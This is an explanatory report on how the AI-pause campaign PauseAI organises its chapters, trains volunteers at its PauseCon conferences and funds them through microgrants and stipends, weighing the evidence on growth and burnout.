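# How PauseAI organises, trains and funds its volunteers

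## How is PauseAI organised, from its Discord server to its national chapters?

PauseAI is an international campaign to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. He had put his job on hold because of existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Volunteers do most of the work, in national chapters and local groups. They ask governments to sign a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until there is a known way to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. The current wording of this demand dates from September 2025, when PauseAI removed the word "temporary" because some people took it to mean that the pause would be short.

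Two organisations share the name PauseAI. PauseAI Global, usually called PauseAI, is a Dutch foundation that supports and coordinates chapters outside the United States. PauseAI US is a separate American organisation with its own leaders, funding and volunteers.

### Why PauseAI wants a constituency

Other groups already brief politicians on AI risk and draft policy for them. PauseAI argues that a mass organisation is needed because a good briefing gives a politician no reason to act on it. Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI's UK chapter, and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, make this case most fully in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising post from mid-2026.

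They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, believes most of it and then does nothing. Acting would use up her political capital and start a fight with an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and no voter has written to her about the subject. If many constituents had instead spent six months telling her that they care and will remember it at the next election, she could act on the same briefing and defend her decision to her colleagues. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares her to a fund manager, who keeps his clients if he loses money along with the whole market but goes broke if he loses it alone.

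The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. At a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, recalled a politician's staff claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Both stories fit the argument, though a politician with no intention of acting might say the same things. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that governments agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They answer that companies and governments have such strong incentives to press on with AI that only an organised public will counter them.

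PauseAI names five conditions for a pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical and legal framework ready for use, and the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action. It leaves elite agreement and the framework mostly to experts and policy organisations, and works on the other three. That choice largely explains how it is organised, since it has to be present in many countries at once, make the same demand in all of them, and be in place before the event happens.

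### From a chat server to a foundation

Meindertsma began with a server on Discord, a chat platform where communities can run multiple text and voice channels. He recruited the first members online, and they met in weekly group calls. Only a handful of people came to the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Individual volunteers then started groups in their own countries by handing out flyers or writing to policymakers, and the groups that grew into national chapters set up their own weekly calls and Discord servers. Most of these people had never organised anything political before.

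In 2024 volunteers still did almost all of PauseAI's work. It organised them into teams for tasks such as fundraising and mobilisation. Each team had a leader, regular meetings and its own role on the Discord server. On 13 February that year PauseAI registered as Stichting PauseAI, a Dutch foundation with charitable tax status, according to its *Legal Information*.

This kind of growth was fragile. Da Rui and Fournes call it "a bit of a random walk" because a chapter needed at least one highly motivated volunteer and somebody to guide them through the first stages. If one or two people became busy or moved away, the group could end, and some did. Even the British chapter, now among the strongest, depended largely on one person until about 2025. Its organiser recalls in *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 post, running it mostly alone before a deputy director joined and volunteers began to launch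 their own local groups.

PauseAI's own counts still show a steady rise. In September 2025 it reported over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. According to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, volunteers in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India formed groups later that year, bringing the total to 15, and many chapters grew out of discussions on Discord. By mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes counted "more than fifteen" national groups.

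These totals can evidently include very small or short-lived groups. The 15 groups of late 2025 included India, yet da Rui and Fournes wrote a few months later that PauseAI had not yet built an organised presence in Asia. The French chapter, by contrast, has more than a hundred paying members, staff on its own payroll and ten local groups founded since December 2025. In the discussion of *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's organiser estimated that it had about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably turn up when asked.

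### The reorganisation of 2025–26

Until late 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people set PauseAI's direction, though attendance could vary from meeting to meeting. In December 2025, Maxime Fournes, until then head of the French chapter, became chief executive. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* also named Clémence Peyrot, a former campaign manager at an animal advocacy organisation, as his successor in France. Over the following months, a small paid team replaced the leadership team.

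According to PauseAI's March 2026 description of its new structure, an executive team of three makes the decisions. Fournes is responsible for strategy, budget and major outside relationships. Irina Tavera, the organising director, manages chapters, volunteers and campaigns, and Jonathan Moody, the communications director, handles messaging and the press. A board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, but stays out of daily operations. Meindertsma chairs the board, whose members are unpaid.

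Senior volunteers now have an invitation-only advisory council that meets monthly. Under its principle of "disagree and commit", members may argue against a proposal but respect the executive team's decision once it is made. Experienced volunteers no longer share in making decisions, but the organisation now has a team that is responsible for making them and can be held accountable.

PauseAI Global pays "chapter directors" to run the chapters it considers most strategically important. The other chapters have "chapter leads", who are either volunteers or employees of the chapter. The directors and leads all meet monthly and check in regularly with Tavera.

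### What the charter asks of groups and chapters

The rules for the whole network came last, in the Federation Charter of 26 March 2026 (PauseAI, 2026). The charter defines PauseAI as a global federation of local groups and chapters that share a mission, values and a message but run their own work with considerable autonomy. Its three tiers, which include the local group and the chapter, differ in maturity, accountability, and how much support and responsibility comes with each.

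A local group is any informal group of volunteers, in one city or across a country, who want to campaign in PauseAI's name. It can be independent or part of a national chapter. Before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on the website, it needs approval from the head of the chapter in its country or from the organising director. A chapter is a formally recognised group that has shown it can run sustained campaigns, maintain a core team and keep to PauseAI's standards. It has additional duties beyond those of a local group and more responsibility for the movement's reputation, and it gets more support from the central organisation in return.

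PauseAI's guide to national groups, in a version of March 2026, fills in the practical side. A chapter signs a memorandum of understanding with PauseAI Global and appoints a national lead and a communications lead. Each month it should:

- hold a strategy meeting and share the notes with PauseAI Global
- recruit new members and collect signatures for PauseAI's statement
- put on a social event
- carry out one campaign action, such as a leafleting session, a petition or a meeting with an official's staff

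A chapter should also stage a public protest or picket every three months. PauseAI treats these requirements as targets and accepts that some chapters will not always meet them. If a chapter falls short for three months without explanation, the organising director gets in touch, and the chapter either receives help to rebuild or goes back to being an informal community. PauseAI recommends the informal communities to anyone who does not want this much commitment.

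PauseAI Global gives each chapter sign-up and onboarding systems, flyers and other materials, coaching, and the chance to apply for small grants. Each chapter also adopts a short set of founding documents: the core values, the mission statement, the public positions, guidance on messaging and a code of conduct. A chapter may add to these but not contradict them, and PauseAI Global can withdraw a chapter's licence to use the brand. The executive team chooses the themes of international campaigns after consulting the chapters, which then adapt them. Da Rui and Fournes say that chapters decide "almost everything else".

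Chapters' own initiatives support that. The German chapter issued a public statement calling on its government to back red lines for AI, and 152 professors signed it. The French chapter collected AI safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections, then built a campaign around the G7 summit and packaged it as a kit for other chapters to reuse. Boero (2026) reported in early November 2026, in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, that the French chapter had called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty.

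### How a newcomer reaches a local group

New volunteers fill in a form on PauseAI's website, and PauseAI then invites them to an online welcome meeting or a local social event. Volunteers on the onboarding team host the welcome calls once a fortnight and commit to two to five hours a week for at least three months. They also write to new members on Discord, follow up, and sometimes arrange a one-to-one call to work out what the person might do. Before the reorganisation, the onboarding team invited every volunteer to a one-to-one call and asked them to act with a local group, start a new one, or join one of the international teams. Group welcome calls take far less of the team's time, which matters because around two hundred people apply to volunteer every month. Da Rui and Fournes admit that across the federation newcomers arrive faster than PauseAI can take them in, though some chapters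 still have room.

PauseAI also passes the details of new sign-ups to a contact in their national group, so that someone nearby can write to them. A newcomer whose city has no group can start one. PauseAI's guide to local organising recommends opening a chat on a locally popular app, posting the invitation link in a Discord channel for local communities, finding a partner to share the work, and contacting the national group. Discord moderators then add the new group to the website. Since March 2026, this has required approval under the charter.

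Many people still first meet the movement on Discord, but it is no longer the main place for decisions. Before the reorganisation, PauseAI said most of its coordination happened there. Discord is now used for discussion and day-to-day coordination, while decisions and documents go into Notion, a searchable workspace. PauseAI records each significant decision, along with who made it, when and why, under the rule "if it's not written down, it doesn't exist." Decisions made in a busy chat soon scroll out of sight, so volunteers who missed the conversation may never learn of them.

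In February 2026, PauseAI still told anyone who wanted to found a national group to start by opening a project channel on Discord. In the March version of its guide, it tells them to email the chief executive instead. PauseAI Global then holds a first meeting with the founder, contacts everyone in the country who has already signed up, and helps the founder put together a team and a launch plan.

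The Discord server is large but not especially busy. PauseAI's list of achievements includes more than 2,000 members on the server and more than 100 volunteers, and its legal page gives an average of 100 messages a day. The member and volunteer figures are milestones, not exact counts, but they suggest that most people on the server read more than they organise, and that the harder task is getting them to meet others in person.

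### How Germany founds a local group

The German chapter has turned that task into a routine, which da Rui and Fournes describe with the help of its co-lead, Benjamin Schmidt. First a local leader emerges, either from the existing volunteers or through contact with groups interested in AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A volunteer who manages local groups full time then plans a first event with the people in that city, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online.

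After the event, the group joins a monthly call with the other local groups and appears in a table of performance indicators. The national chapter offers meeting topics and activities to groups that want them. Many groups prefer to try their own ideas, and if one works, others copy it. The chapter also promises to keep a group going if its leader leaves.

This last step addresses the problem that ended earlier groups, the loss of one or two key people. It does not quite remove that risk, because the procedure depends on one full-time volunteer who is willing to travel. The method is sensible, but its results are still unknown because Da Rui and Fournes give no figures for how many groups have started this way or how many have lasted.

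### The first joint campaign

The federation first acted as one body in February 2026, around the AI Impact Summit in India. PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email their own policymakers before world leaders met there from 16 to 20 February. Twelve chapters took part. According to da Rui and Fournes, the campaign produced thousands of petition signatures and thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

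PauseAI has also given its chapters Activoice, a tool that lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Each chapter keeps its own list of politicians to target, so supporters in many countries can send the same demand to their own politicians. The French chapter estimated that its supporters used the tool to send over 1,000 emails to decision-makers during a second joint campaign, which was about jobs. PauseAI got its first real participation figures from the first campaign run on Activoice. Before then, it had no way to track participation.

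Da Rui and Fournes argue that supporters' emails to politicians don't need to be polished or persuasive, because their purpose is to show that voters care. They leave persuasion to the expert who gives the briefing. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement gets political leaders' attention through its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. But they also argue that a letter counts because the writer took the time to find out whom to address and to think about what to say. Activoice saves supporters most of that trouble, so it probably increases the number of emails but makes each one a weaker sign of commitment. PauseAI can count the emails sent, but in mid-2026 it was still setting up a database to log the replies.

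The campaign is better evidence that a dozen chapters could already act together than of how the new structure works. It took place more than a month before PauseAI adopted the charter, and da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that chapters delivered the most visible work of early 2026 and had largely planned it before the change of leadership.

### How PauseAI US differs

PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) non-profit, so it is exempt from federal income tax and donors can deduct their gifts. It campaigns for the same kind of treaty through media work, local groups and lobbying by volunteers. Alvaro Cuba, its development director, said in the discussion of da Rui and Fournes's post that it had three staff: himself, Felix de Simone and the executive director, Holly Elmore.

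Those three support the local groups of PauseAI US, which has founded more than 50 in 25 states. That figure includes any that are no longer active. PauseAI US recruits group leaders by open application. *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders apply today*, a call from April 2025, sought volunteers with some knowledge of AI governance who could spare five to ten hours a week. The groups can focus more on a single legislature than the federation can, and by its own count PauseAI US has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted over 5,000 calls and emails.

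The separation has not always been clear to outsiders. In early 2026, PauseAI's website still listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters. That year, PauseAI formally withdrew its endorsement of the American organisation in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

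## What happens at PauseCon, and how does PauseAI train organisers?

PauseAI receives more offers of help than its small staff can handle, so it relies on volunteers to train one another. Da Rui and Fournes call this recursive organising. Experienced organisers train new ones, who go on to train others, which lets PauseAI grow without waiting to hire more central staff. A chapter lead is supposed to teach the people around them to do the work and help the best of them become leaders too. Da Rui and Fournes credit Ella Baker with building parts of the American civil rights movement in this way.

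Recursive organising only produces growth if enough people stay. Suppose ten organisers each train two others in a year, making thirty. If twenty have stopped by the end of the year, the movement is back to ten. The value of PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference, therefore depends on what its attendees do in the months afterwards.

### The research behind recursive organising

Da Rui and Fournes draw on research into older movements. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes organising from mobilising. Mobilising means getting people to turn up or sign something once, while organising means developing their ability to recruit, plan and lead, which can build deeper and longer-lasting power. Han found that the most active associations did both. PauseAI also does both, mobilising supporters with its one-minute email tool and using PauseCon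 to turn some of them into organisers. But Han studied established associations, and most of PauseAI's chapters are young and small.

In 1986, the sociologist Doug McAdam examined who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their social ties to other participants and their earlier organising experience, and less in the strength of their convictions. PauseAI can create such ties by bringing newcomers together, but most of its volunteers have no organising experience when they join. The comparison is loose because handing out leaflets in Brussels takes time and some nerve but doesn't put anyone's life at risk, and ties may matter less when volunteers risk less.

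Damon Centola's *How Behavior Spreads* (2018) argues that news can spread through a single chance contact, but people usually need encouragement from several others they trust before they do something demanding or controversial. Centola calls this second kind of spreading complex contagion. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that volunteers who talk to their friends and colleagues can win public commitments that a broadcast campaign cannot.

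PauseCon attendees make friends from many countries and then go home, sometimes to places where they know no other campaigners. If Centola is right, the conference will do most for people who can join or quickly form a local group when they return. A German attendee can get help from the national chapter with founding a group, while someone from a country without a chapter starts with much less support.

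### The four PauseCons so far

PauseAI Global has run three PauseCons, two in London and one in Brussels, and PauseAI US has run one in Washington. PauseAI wants organisers to leave the conferences with the skills, confidence and motivation to build local groups and run campaigns. It looks for people who will commit significant time to volunteering. Participation is free, and PauseAI offers many attendees free accommodation.

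Attendance figures for the first conference differ. PauseAI UK's event page, *PauseCon London 2025*, lists 96 attendees. PauseAI UK's review of its first year gives around 60 volunteers, and PauseAI's September 2025 newsletter gives "over 50". The only figure for the latest conference is the 107 listed on PauseAI's event page, *PauseCon London 2026*.

| Conference | Dates | Reported attendance | Main training | Closing events |
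|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 28–29 June 2025 | Over 50, around 60 or 96 | Community building, social media, digital organising | Protest |
| Brussels | 21–23 February 2026 | About 80, from 15 countries | Campaign strategy, communications, community organising | Conference in the European Parliament, then a protest |
| Washington (PauseAI US) | 11–14 April 2026 | At least 60 with meetings arranged | Lobbying | Meetings with congressional offices and a protest |
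| London | 5–7 September 2026 | 107 | Community building, social media, digital organising, canvassing | Panel with British politicians |

Outside speakers at the first conference included Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. For practice, volunteers handed out flyers, created social media posts, discussed strategy and held a protest. According to da Rui and Fournes, some had already run a small organisation or talked to policymakers, while others still felt awkward discussing AI risk with their families.

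PauseAI first scheduled the Brussels conference for December 2025 but moved it to February because several speakers and attendees could not come just before Christmas, according to its November newsletter. The new date also allowed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, to take part. After a weekend of workshops, the volunteers began their last day with a conference inside the European Parliament, which eight MEPs attended.

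There Fournes answered an objection that PauseAI often faces, that a European initiative is pointless if the United States refuses to join. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports his argument that countries built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that Europe has its own leverage because the most advanced AI chips depend on machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional restrictions on development above certain levels of capability. His suggestion was more concrete than general agreement about the risks, but it did not commit anyone to a pause.

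Around 100 people then protested outside. PauseAI had planned the demonstration as part of the training weekend, with placards from a sign-making workshop and a large black box to represent the opacity of AI systems. The public could also join, so the 100 may include people who did not attend PauseCon.

The programme for the September 2026 PauseCon in London put more weight on keeping groups going. PauseAI announced workshops on building and sustaining chapters, communicating catastrophic risk, and planning campaigns and coalitions. It also scheduled a canvassing session so attendees could practise what they had learned. The announcement does not mention a closing protest.

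### Washington: from the workshop to Congress

The PauseAI US conference is the best example of how the training works, because volunteers used it the next day. The agenda in PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* scheduled workshops for Sunday 12 April, meetings on Capitol Hill and a protest for Monday, and more meetings for Tuesday. A participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which develops proposals for governing advanced AI, later wrote a detailed and favourable account of the conference.

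In the lobbying workshop, trainers told volunteers to ask every office to support an international treaty halting frontier AI development and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, volunteers could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. They also had requests for members of particular committees. For example, they would ask members who worked on foreign affairs for a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty.

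The trainers also prepared volunteers for objections. If a staff member said that China would never stop, a volunteer could answer that China does not want to lose control of AI either, and that bitter rivals reached agreements during the Cold War. If the staff member doubted that anyone could verify a treaty, the volunteer could point out that the supply chain for AI chips has a few bottlenecks that governments could monitor.

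The speakers disagreed on some points. Leahy advised saying "multilateral agreement" because the Senate has to ratify a treaty. The participant from MIRI thought this suited a policy expert better than a concerned constituent, who could simply ask for a treaty. Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, recommended moralising and confrontational advocacy in her talk, but the workshop taught volunteers to have polite, professional conversations.

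Felix de Simone of PauseAI US arranged the meetings, which were mostly with congressional staff. Where he could not get an appointment, volunteers dropped in to leave material and ask for a contact. Nobody was available at Senator Cory Booker's office, so the group took contact details. Representative Veronica Escobar had planned to meet de Simone and the participant from MIRI herself, but because of a vote she could only say hello.

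Volunteers often worked in pairs, with one explaining the technology and the other the policy. Congressional staff asked how soon dangerous systems might arrive and whether PauseAI US worked with the AI companies, which it does not. The participant found it hard to judge how the meetings had gone because the staff are polite to everyone. PauseAI US told volunteers to treat each meeting as a beginning and follow up. One local organiser had already described contacting his representative's office for weeks before it was persuaded.

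De Simone's help let many people lobby Congress within two days, but it meant they skipped arranging the meetings, one of the harder steps. The participant regretted getting so little practice at this. A volunteer who wants to train others at home will need to know how to do it.

The protest drew little attention from passers-by. The participant valued it mainly because it made the volunteers feel part of a group, the kind of tie PauseAI US would encourage, given McAdam's research.

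### Training between conferences

Between conferences, volunteers can learn from PauseAI Global's written guides to flyering, protesting, local organising, lobbying and writing emails. In the local organising guide, which covers the most ground, PauseAI tells organisers to begin with a campaign plan because groups that act without one tend to lose focus. They should choose a goal, work backwards to the tactics that might achieve it, and decide how many hours they can spare. A sample plan for persuading members of Congress to support a treaty sets targets of ten opinion pieces or letters in local newspapers, fifty phone calls and fifty letters from constituents.

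The guide recommends recruiting friends, classmates and colleagues first, and asking them to do something specific, such as coming to a meeting the next evening. The organiser then meets each new volunteer one to one, finds out what they would enjoy doing and agrees on a role. One person might become the group's media coordinator, writing to newspapers and sending press releases before protests. Another might build relationships with environmental groups or trade unions.

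In the guide's letter-writing workshop, a single session on media work, the organiser explains why letters to newspapers matter and how to write a good one. Volunteers then spend 20 to 30 minutes drafting letters, comment on one another's drafts and send their letters to a particular newspaper. PauseAI recommends the workshop for people who already know the arguments. For the general public, it suggests a talk or documentary, followed immediately by writing to or calling a politician.

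The guide also covers groups that fizzle out. PauseAI accepts that some volunteers will lose interest, but thinks organisers can prevent much of this by giving people a say in plans, matching them with tasks they like and holding social events. It also advises groups to keep recruiting to replace those who leave. This is sensible advice, but a group that keeps replacing its volunteers can stay the same size for years without producing any new organisers.

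PauseAI Australia offers more personal help. In the discussion of da Rui and Fournes's post, one of the chapter's co-founders recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician and then doing badly at a first meeting with a politician's staff. The chapter now shares sample emails and compares the replies that volunteers receive. An experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting, talk it over with them afterwards, or go in their place. One letter from a volunteer in Tasmania led to the offer of a meeting, which the volunteer asked a more experienced colleague to attend.

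The co-founder learned by doing the work badly, then helped make it easier for the next person. This comes closest to what recursive organising should look like. Sending a colleague to the meeting is also useful, though the newcomer learns less from it. The chapter is still working out how to track which of its actions work.

PauseAI US trains organisers more formally. It recruits volunteers as group leaders and teaches them to run events, collect petition signatures and arrange meetings between constituents and lawmakers. Applicants can be students with a few months of campus organising experience or people who have campaigned for decades. PauseAI US has also offered volunteers a summer internship with similar duties and regular workshops.

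Some training is far less demanding. According to its event page, participants in the *Grassroots action workshop* bring a phone and use the PauseAI US website, which finds their senators and representative, provides an editable email, and connects them to all three offices with a suggested script. An evening like this can produce many calls to Congress. In Han's terms it is mobilising, and participants would need further training before they could organise others.

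### What the conferences have produced

PauseAI UK says the first London conference gave the German chapter "renewed purpose" before the chapter organised the professors' statement on AI red lines (PauseAI UK gives the number of signatories as 150 instead of 152). It also says the conference inspired one attendee, Didier Coeurnelle, to initiate and fund the next PauseCon in Brussels.

Da Rui and Fournes report that within weeks of the Brussels event, attendees founded PauseAI Belgium, launched Czechia's largest AI safety events of the year, and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. They also report that the German chapter gained another full-time organiser. PauseAI UK adds that several attendees later met their own MEPs.

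One attendee of the February 2026 conference in Brussels was a software developer who had learned about AI risk from podcasts. In January he came across a video of Leahy's talk at the first PauseCon, which persuaded him to join PauseAI's Discord server. The Brussels conference was the first time he had met people in person who shared his concern. He then quit his job and has volunteered full time since March. He found PauseAI without knowing anyone in it, so recruitment does not always depend on existing ties, but meeting other volunteers seems to have made him much more committed.

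It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without PauseCon. The attendees chose to come, and PauseAI selected people who were ready to give their time, so some of them would probably have founded groups or met politicians anyway. The German statement is especially hard to attribute to PauseCon because da Rui and Fournes say the chapter acted autonomously. PauseAI Belgium is stronger evidence of an effect because it followed so soon after a conference in Brussels, though its founders may already have been planning it.

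Nearly all the accounts also come from organisers or enthusiastic participants, who have more reason to write about successes than failures. Da Rui and Fournes do admit that PauseAI's first team retreat was a disappointment and produced no clear results. They say that PauseAI now decides more carefully what each event should achieve. Independent evidence is scarce. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) collects summaries of grassroots groups, but the groups wrote most of these and nobody independently verified the claims.

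PauseAI's accounts of its conferences don't give the number of attendees who were still active six months or a year later, or how many organisers those attendees trained. The figures for PauseAI US don't show this either. The participant in Washington said it currently had about 30 local groups and aimed to have about 75 by the end of 2026. The total of more than 50 is undated and includes every group ever founded, so the difference between it and the current 30 is not a drop-out rate.

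PauseAI could get a better answer by using McAdam's method of following up everyone who applied. London 2026 had a waiting list, so PauseAI could compare attendees with applicants who did not get a place. Early applicants had a better chance of getting in and may already have been keener, so the comparison would probably overstate the conference's effect slightly. It would still be much more informative than a list of the most successful alumni.

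## How do microgrants and stipends work, and do they prevent burnout?

Organisers returning from PauseCon soon need money for room hire, leaflets and train fares. PauseAI Global offers two kinds of small payment: microgrants, which fund single projects, and volunteer stipends, which support people who give about a day a week. Both make volunteering cheaper, but both are much smaller than a wage. There is no good evidence yet that either prevents burnout.

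### From a forum post to a grant letter

PauseAI launched the microgrants with a post on its Discord server on 6 March 2024 (the date comes from the post's identifier). It said many volunteers could not work on a project for long without "some form of income". PauseAI put up €10,000 from a grant it had received, and a donor called Greg_C pledged another €10,000. Each project could receive up to €1,000, so the total was enough for at least twenty projects.

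To apply for a microgrant, a volunteer described the project in a public forum on the server, said how much money it needed and tagged the microgrants team. A team member then contacted the volunteer to approve the request, reject it or ask for changes. By 2026, PauseAI had a more formal procedure.

| | March 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under €1,000 | Typically under €2,000 |
| Application | A post in a Discord forum | A form, open to people who have joined through the website and signed a volunteer agreement |
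| Decision | One-to-one conversation, sometimes with an immediate yes | Chief executive and organising director, within a month |
| Agreement | Informal | Signed grant letter with the purpose, amount, expected results and timetable |
| Payment | Normally on completion | Usually in advance |
| Afterwards | No set report | Short report and receipts within a month of completion |

The most important change for volunteers is probably that PauseAI now pays in advance. In 2024 they normally had to pay for the venue themselves and wait to be reimbursed, which was hard on anyone without savings. PauseAI may now lose the money if the event never happens, but the grant letter and final report give it some protection. Volunteers must also finish one project and report on it before they can get a second grant. It is also clear who is responsible for each decision.

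The new procedure is slower, though, and a month is too long to wait if a group wants to protest about this week's news. The new form is also private, so other volunteers can't see a proposal and offer to help, as they could on the old forum.

PauseAI has narrowed the purpose of the grants too. In 2024, organisers could ask for a fee for putting on an event. The 2026 rules exclude pay for regular, ongoing work and list the venue, food, drinks and materials as examples of event costs. Volunteers can also apply for money to make videos, run a survey, write a newspaper article or set up a new organisation. PauseAI warns that it may not spread the money evenly between countries, because it chooses projects that fit its strategy.

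PauseAI says it has funded more than €40,000 of microgrant projects, twice the original pledges. At about €2,000 each, that would be about twenty projects, though the real number is probably higher. PauseAI does not publish a list of the projects, their costs or their results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the videos did better than the events, or whether most of the money went to a few countries. It could produce such a list fairly easily from the completion reports it now collects.

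### Stipends at five euros an hour

PauseAI pays a stipend of €175 a month to volunteers who commit to an average of eight hours a week for six months. This works out to about €5 an hour, or €2,100 over a full year. PauseAI chose the amount because €2,100 is the most that Dutch law lets an organisation pay a volunteer tax-free in a year. American citizens and residents cannot apply because PauseAI US manages its own volunteers.

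The stipend has to cover expenses as well as time, because PauseAI says it cannot legally reimburse anything further. An organiser who holds six events a year and spends €100 of the stipend on each would have €1,500 left for 416 hours of work, or about €3.60 an hour. Recipients must also meet the organising director or the head of their national chapter every month to discuss progress and goals. PauseAI can end the stipend if they break the agreement.

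PauseAI claims in its fundraising that €175 a month can turn someone with a few spare hours at the weekend into someone who leads a chapter. This may be true for a student, or in a country where wages are low. But a volunteer who takes home €15 an hour could use the stipend to give up fewer than three hours of paid work a week. The other five or so hours would still have to come out of evenings and weekends. PauseAI also gives preference to people who already contribute consistently, and they must have found the time without a stipend. For many of them, the stipend is probably closer to a contribution towards costs and a form of recognition.

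### Two appeals for stipends

PauseAI has twice asked donors to pay for stipends specifically. Around the end of 2024, it posted *Help the largest AI activist group grow* on Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects and discuss them in public. PauseAI asked for €42,000 to support twenty local organisers for a year. Each would hold at least six events, and at least three had to be letter-writing sessions, protests, leafleting or something similar.

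PauseAI recognised that, under this arrangement, organisers might choose the wrong activities or do too little if it did not explain what it expected. It also recognised that too much control could reduce the initiative and motivation it was paying to support.

The appeal succeeded largely because Greg Colbourn gave about $90,000 before fees, which filled the appeal and left money over for hiring staff. He is probably the Greg_C who had pledged half the money for the first microgrants. PauseAI said at the time that about 80% of its funding came from individuals, but one large donor can account for much of that share. Colbourn's donation was general funding, so it does not show that PauseAI went on to pay twenty stipends, and PauseAI has not said how many it paid.

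The second appeal, "PauseAI's Little Helpers", ran in December 2025 with daily videos about individual volunteers. PauseAI wanted €21,000 to fund at least ten stipends throughout 2026, with any surplus going to microgrants. By 18 January 2026, PauseAI had recorded €10,607.84 from 46 donations, enough for five stipends.

Despite the apparent shortfall, the appeal may have reached its €21,000 target. Some donors had promised to match every gift until it did, and PauseAI does not say whether its total includes their money. If the total excludes the matching money, the appeal raised almost exactly €21,000. If the total includes it, ordinary supporters gave only about a quarter of the target.

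### The funding gap

These are small sums even for PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes put its whole budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000, or about $200,000 a year. They also warned that the money would run out in October 2026, and set out what PauseAI could do with three different amounts:

- With $300,000 a year it could keep its executive team and hold two PauseCons a year, without making them any bigger.
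- With about $1 million it could hire directors for operations, policy and fundraising and two more regional organisers, offer new chapters meaningful start-up money, and concentrate on founding chapters in Asia.
- With about $3.5 million it could employ five regional organisers and a content team, run paid campaigns, and spend roughly ten times as much on chapters.

Ten stipends for a year would use less than a tenth of even the smallest budget. Cutting them would therefore do little to close the gap, and funding many more would not be very expensive.

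PauseAI used to be less exposed to this kind of crisis. According to an older plan, from when nearly everyone worked unpaid, it had about €90,000 in the bank, expected to carry on without new funding, and thought it could afford an organising director. It now has to pay a professional team every month. Da Rui and Fournes want a fundraising director partly so that PauseAI is never again "one grant away from closing".

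In the discussion of their post, Fournes announced a donation that should keep the organisation going for about two more months, until roughly December 2026. He said PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers if the money started to run out. No public accounts show whether it has since closed its funding gap. The foundation's first annual report, which PauseAI promised by the end of June 2026, covers only the period up to December 2025, so it would not show this either.

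The reorganisation has also made some chapters responsible for their own funding. PauseAI UK costs around £100,000 a year, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI Global had paid for all of it, but could do so only until the end of June 2026. In an appeal from about that time, PauseAI UK said it had enough money for three months at its lowest level of spending. It had raised around £13,000 in two months, a rate that would cover just over three quarters of its usual costs. PauseAI Australia is in a safer position because it relies less on PauseAI Global. One of its directors said that its volunteers would keep working even if the global organisation stopped for a while, though they would miss its support.

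### Strain, discouragement and burnout

PauseAI depends heavily on a few people, and losing them has ended some of its groups. That is a serious weakness, but the people who left did not necessarily burn out. People also leave campaigns because they have a baby or start a new job, and a volunteer can be discouraged without being exhausted.

The Australian co-founder who did badly at a first political meeting is a good example of a discouraged volunteer. The politician's staff opened by saying that policy on advanced AI was not their department and that they could do nothing about it. The co-founder wondered why the staff had agreed to meet, and left "confused and demoralised". Money would not have helped much, though the mentoring that the chapter now offers might have. The co-founder still feels unsuited to advocacy by temperament and skill, but has carried on.

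Others have taken on far more work and speak happily about it. Fournes worked for PauseAI full time and unpaid for two years, mostly on the French chapter, and says he is prouder of that than of anything else he has done. The software developer who gave up his job after the Brussels conference says that building a movement around an idea that is not yet mainstream is hard but "super rewarding".

None of these people describes burning out. This is weak evidence that burnout is rare, because all of them were still involved and were commenting on a fundraising post. A volunteer who left exhausted in 2024 would have had little reason to comment. PauseAI would learn more by asking people who have left.

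Research on activists in other movements can suggest what to look for in PauseAI, but it cannot show how many of its volunteers are exhausted. Da Rui and Fournes cite 1993 research by Doug McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen, which found that social ties tend to bring people into a movement when joining supports an identity they already have, such as being a worried parent. They infer that local groups also help to keep people, because worrying about AI is normal there. This is plausible, especially for someone whose colleagues find the subject embarrassing, but the 1993 research was about why people join rather than why they stay. A friendly group can also make it harder for volunteers to refuse more work.

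### Relief or obligation?

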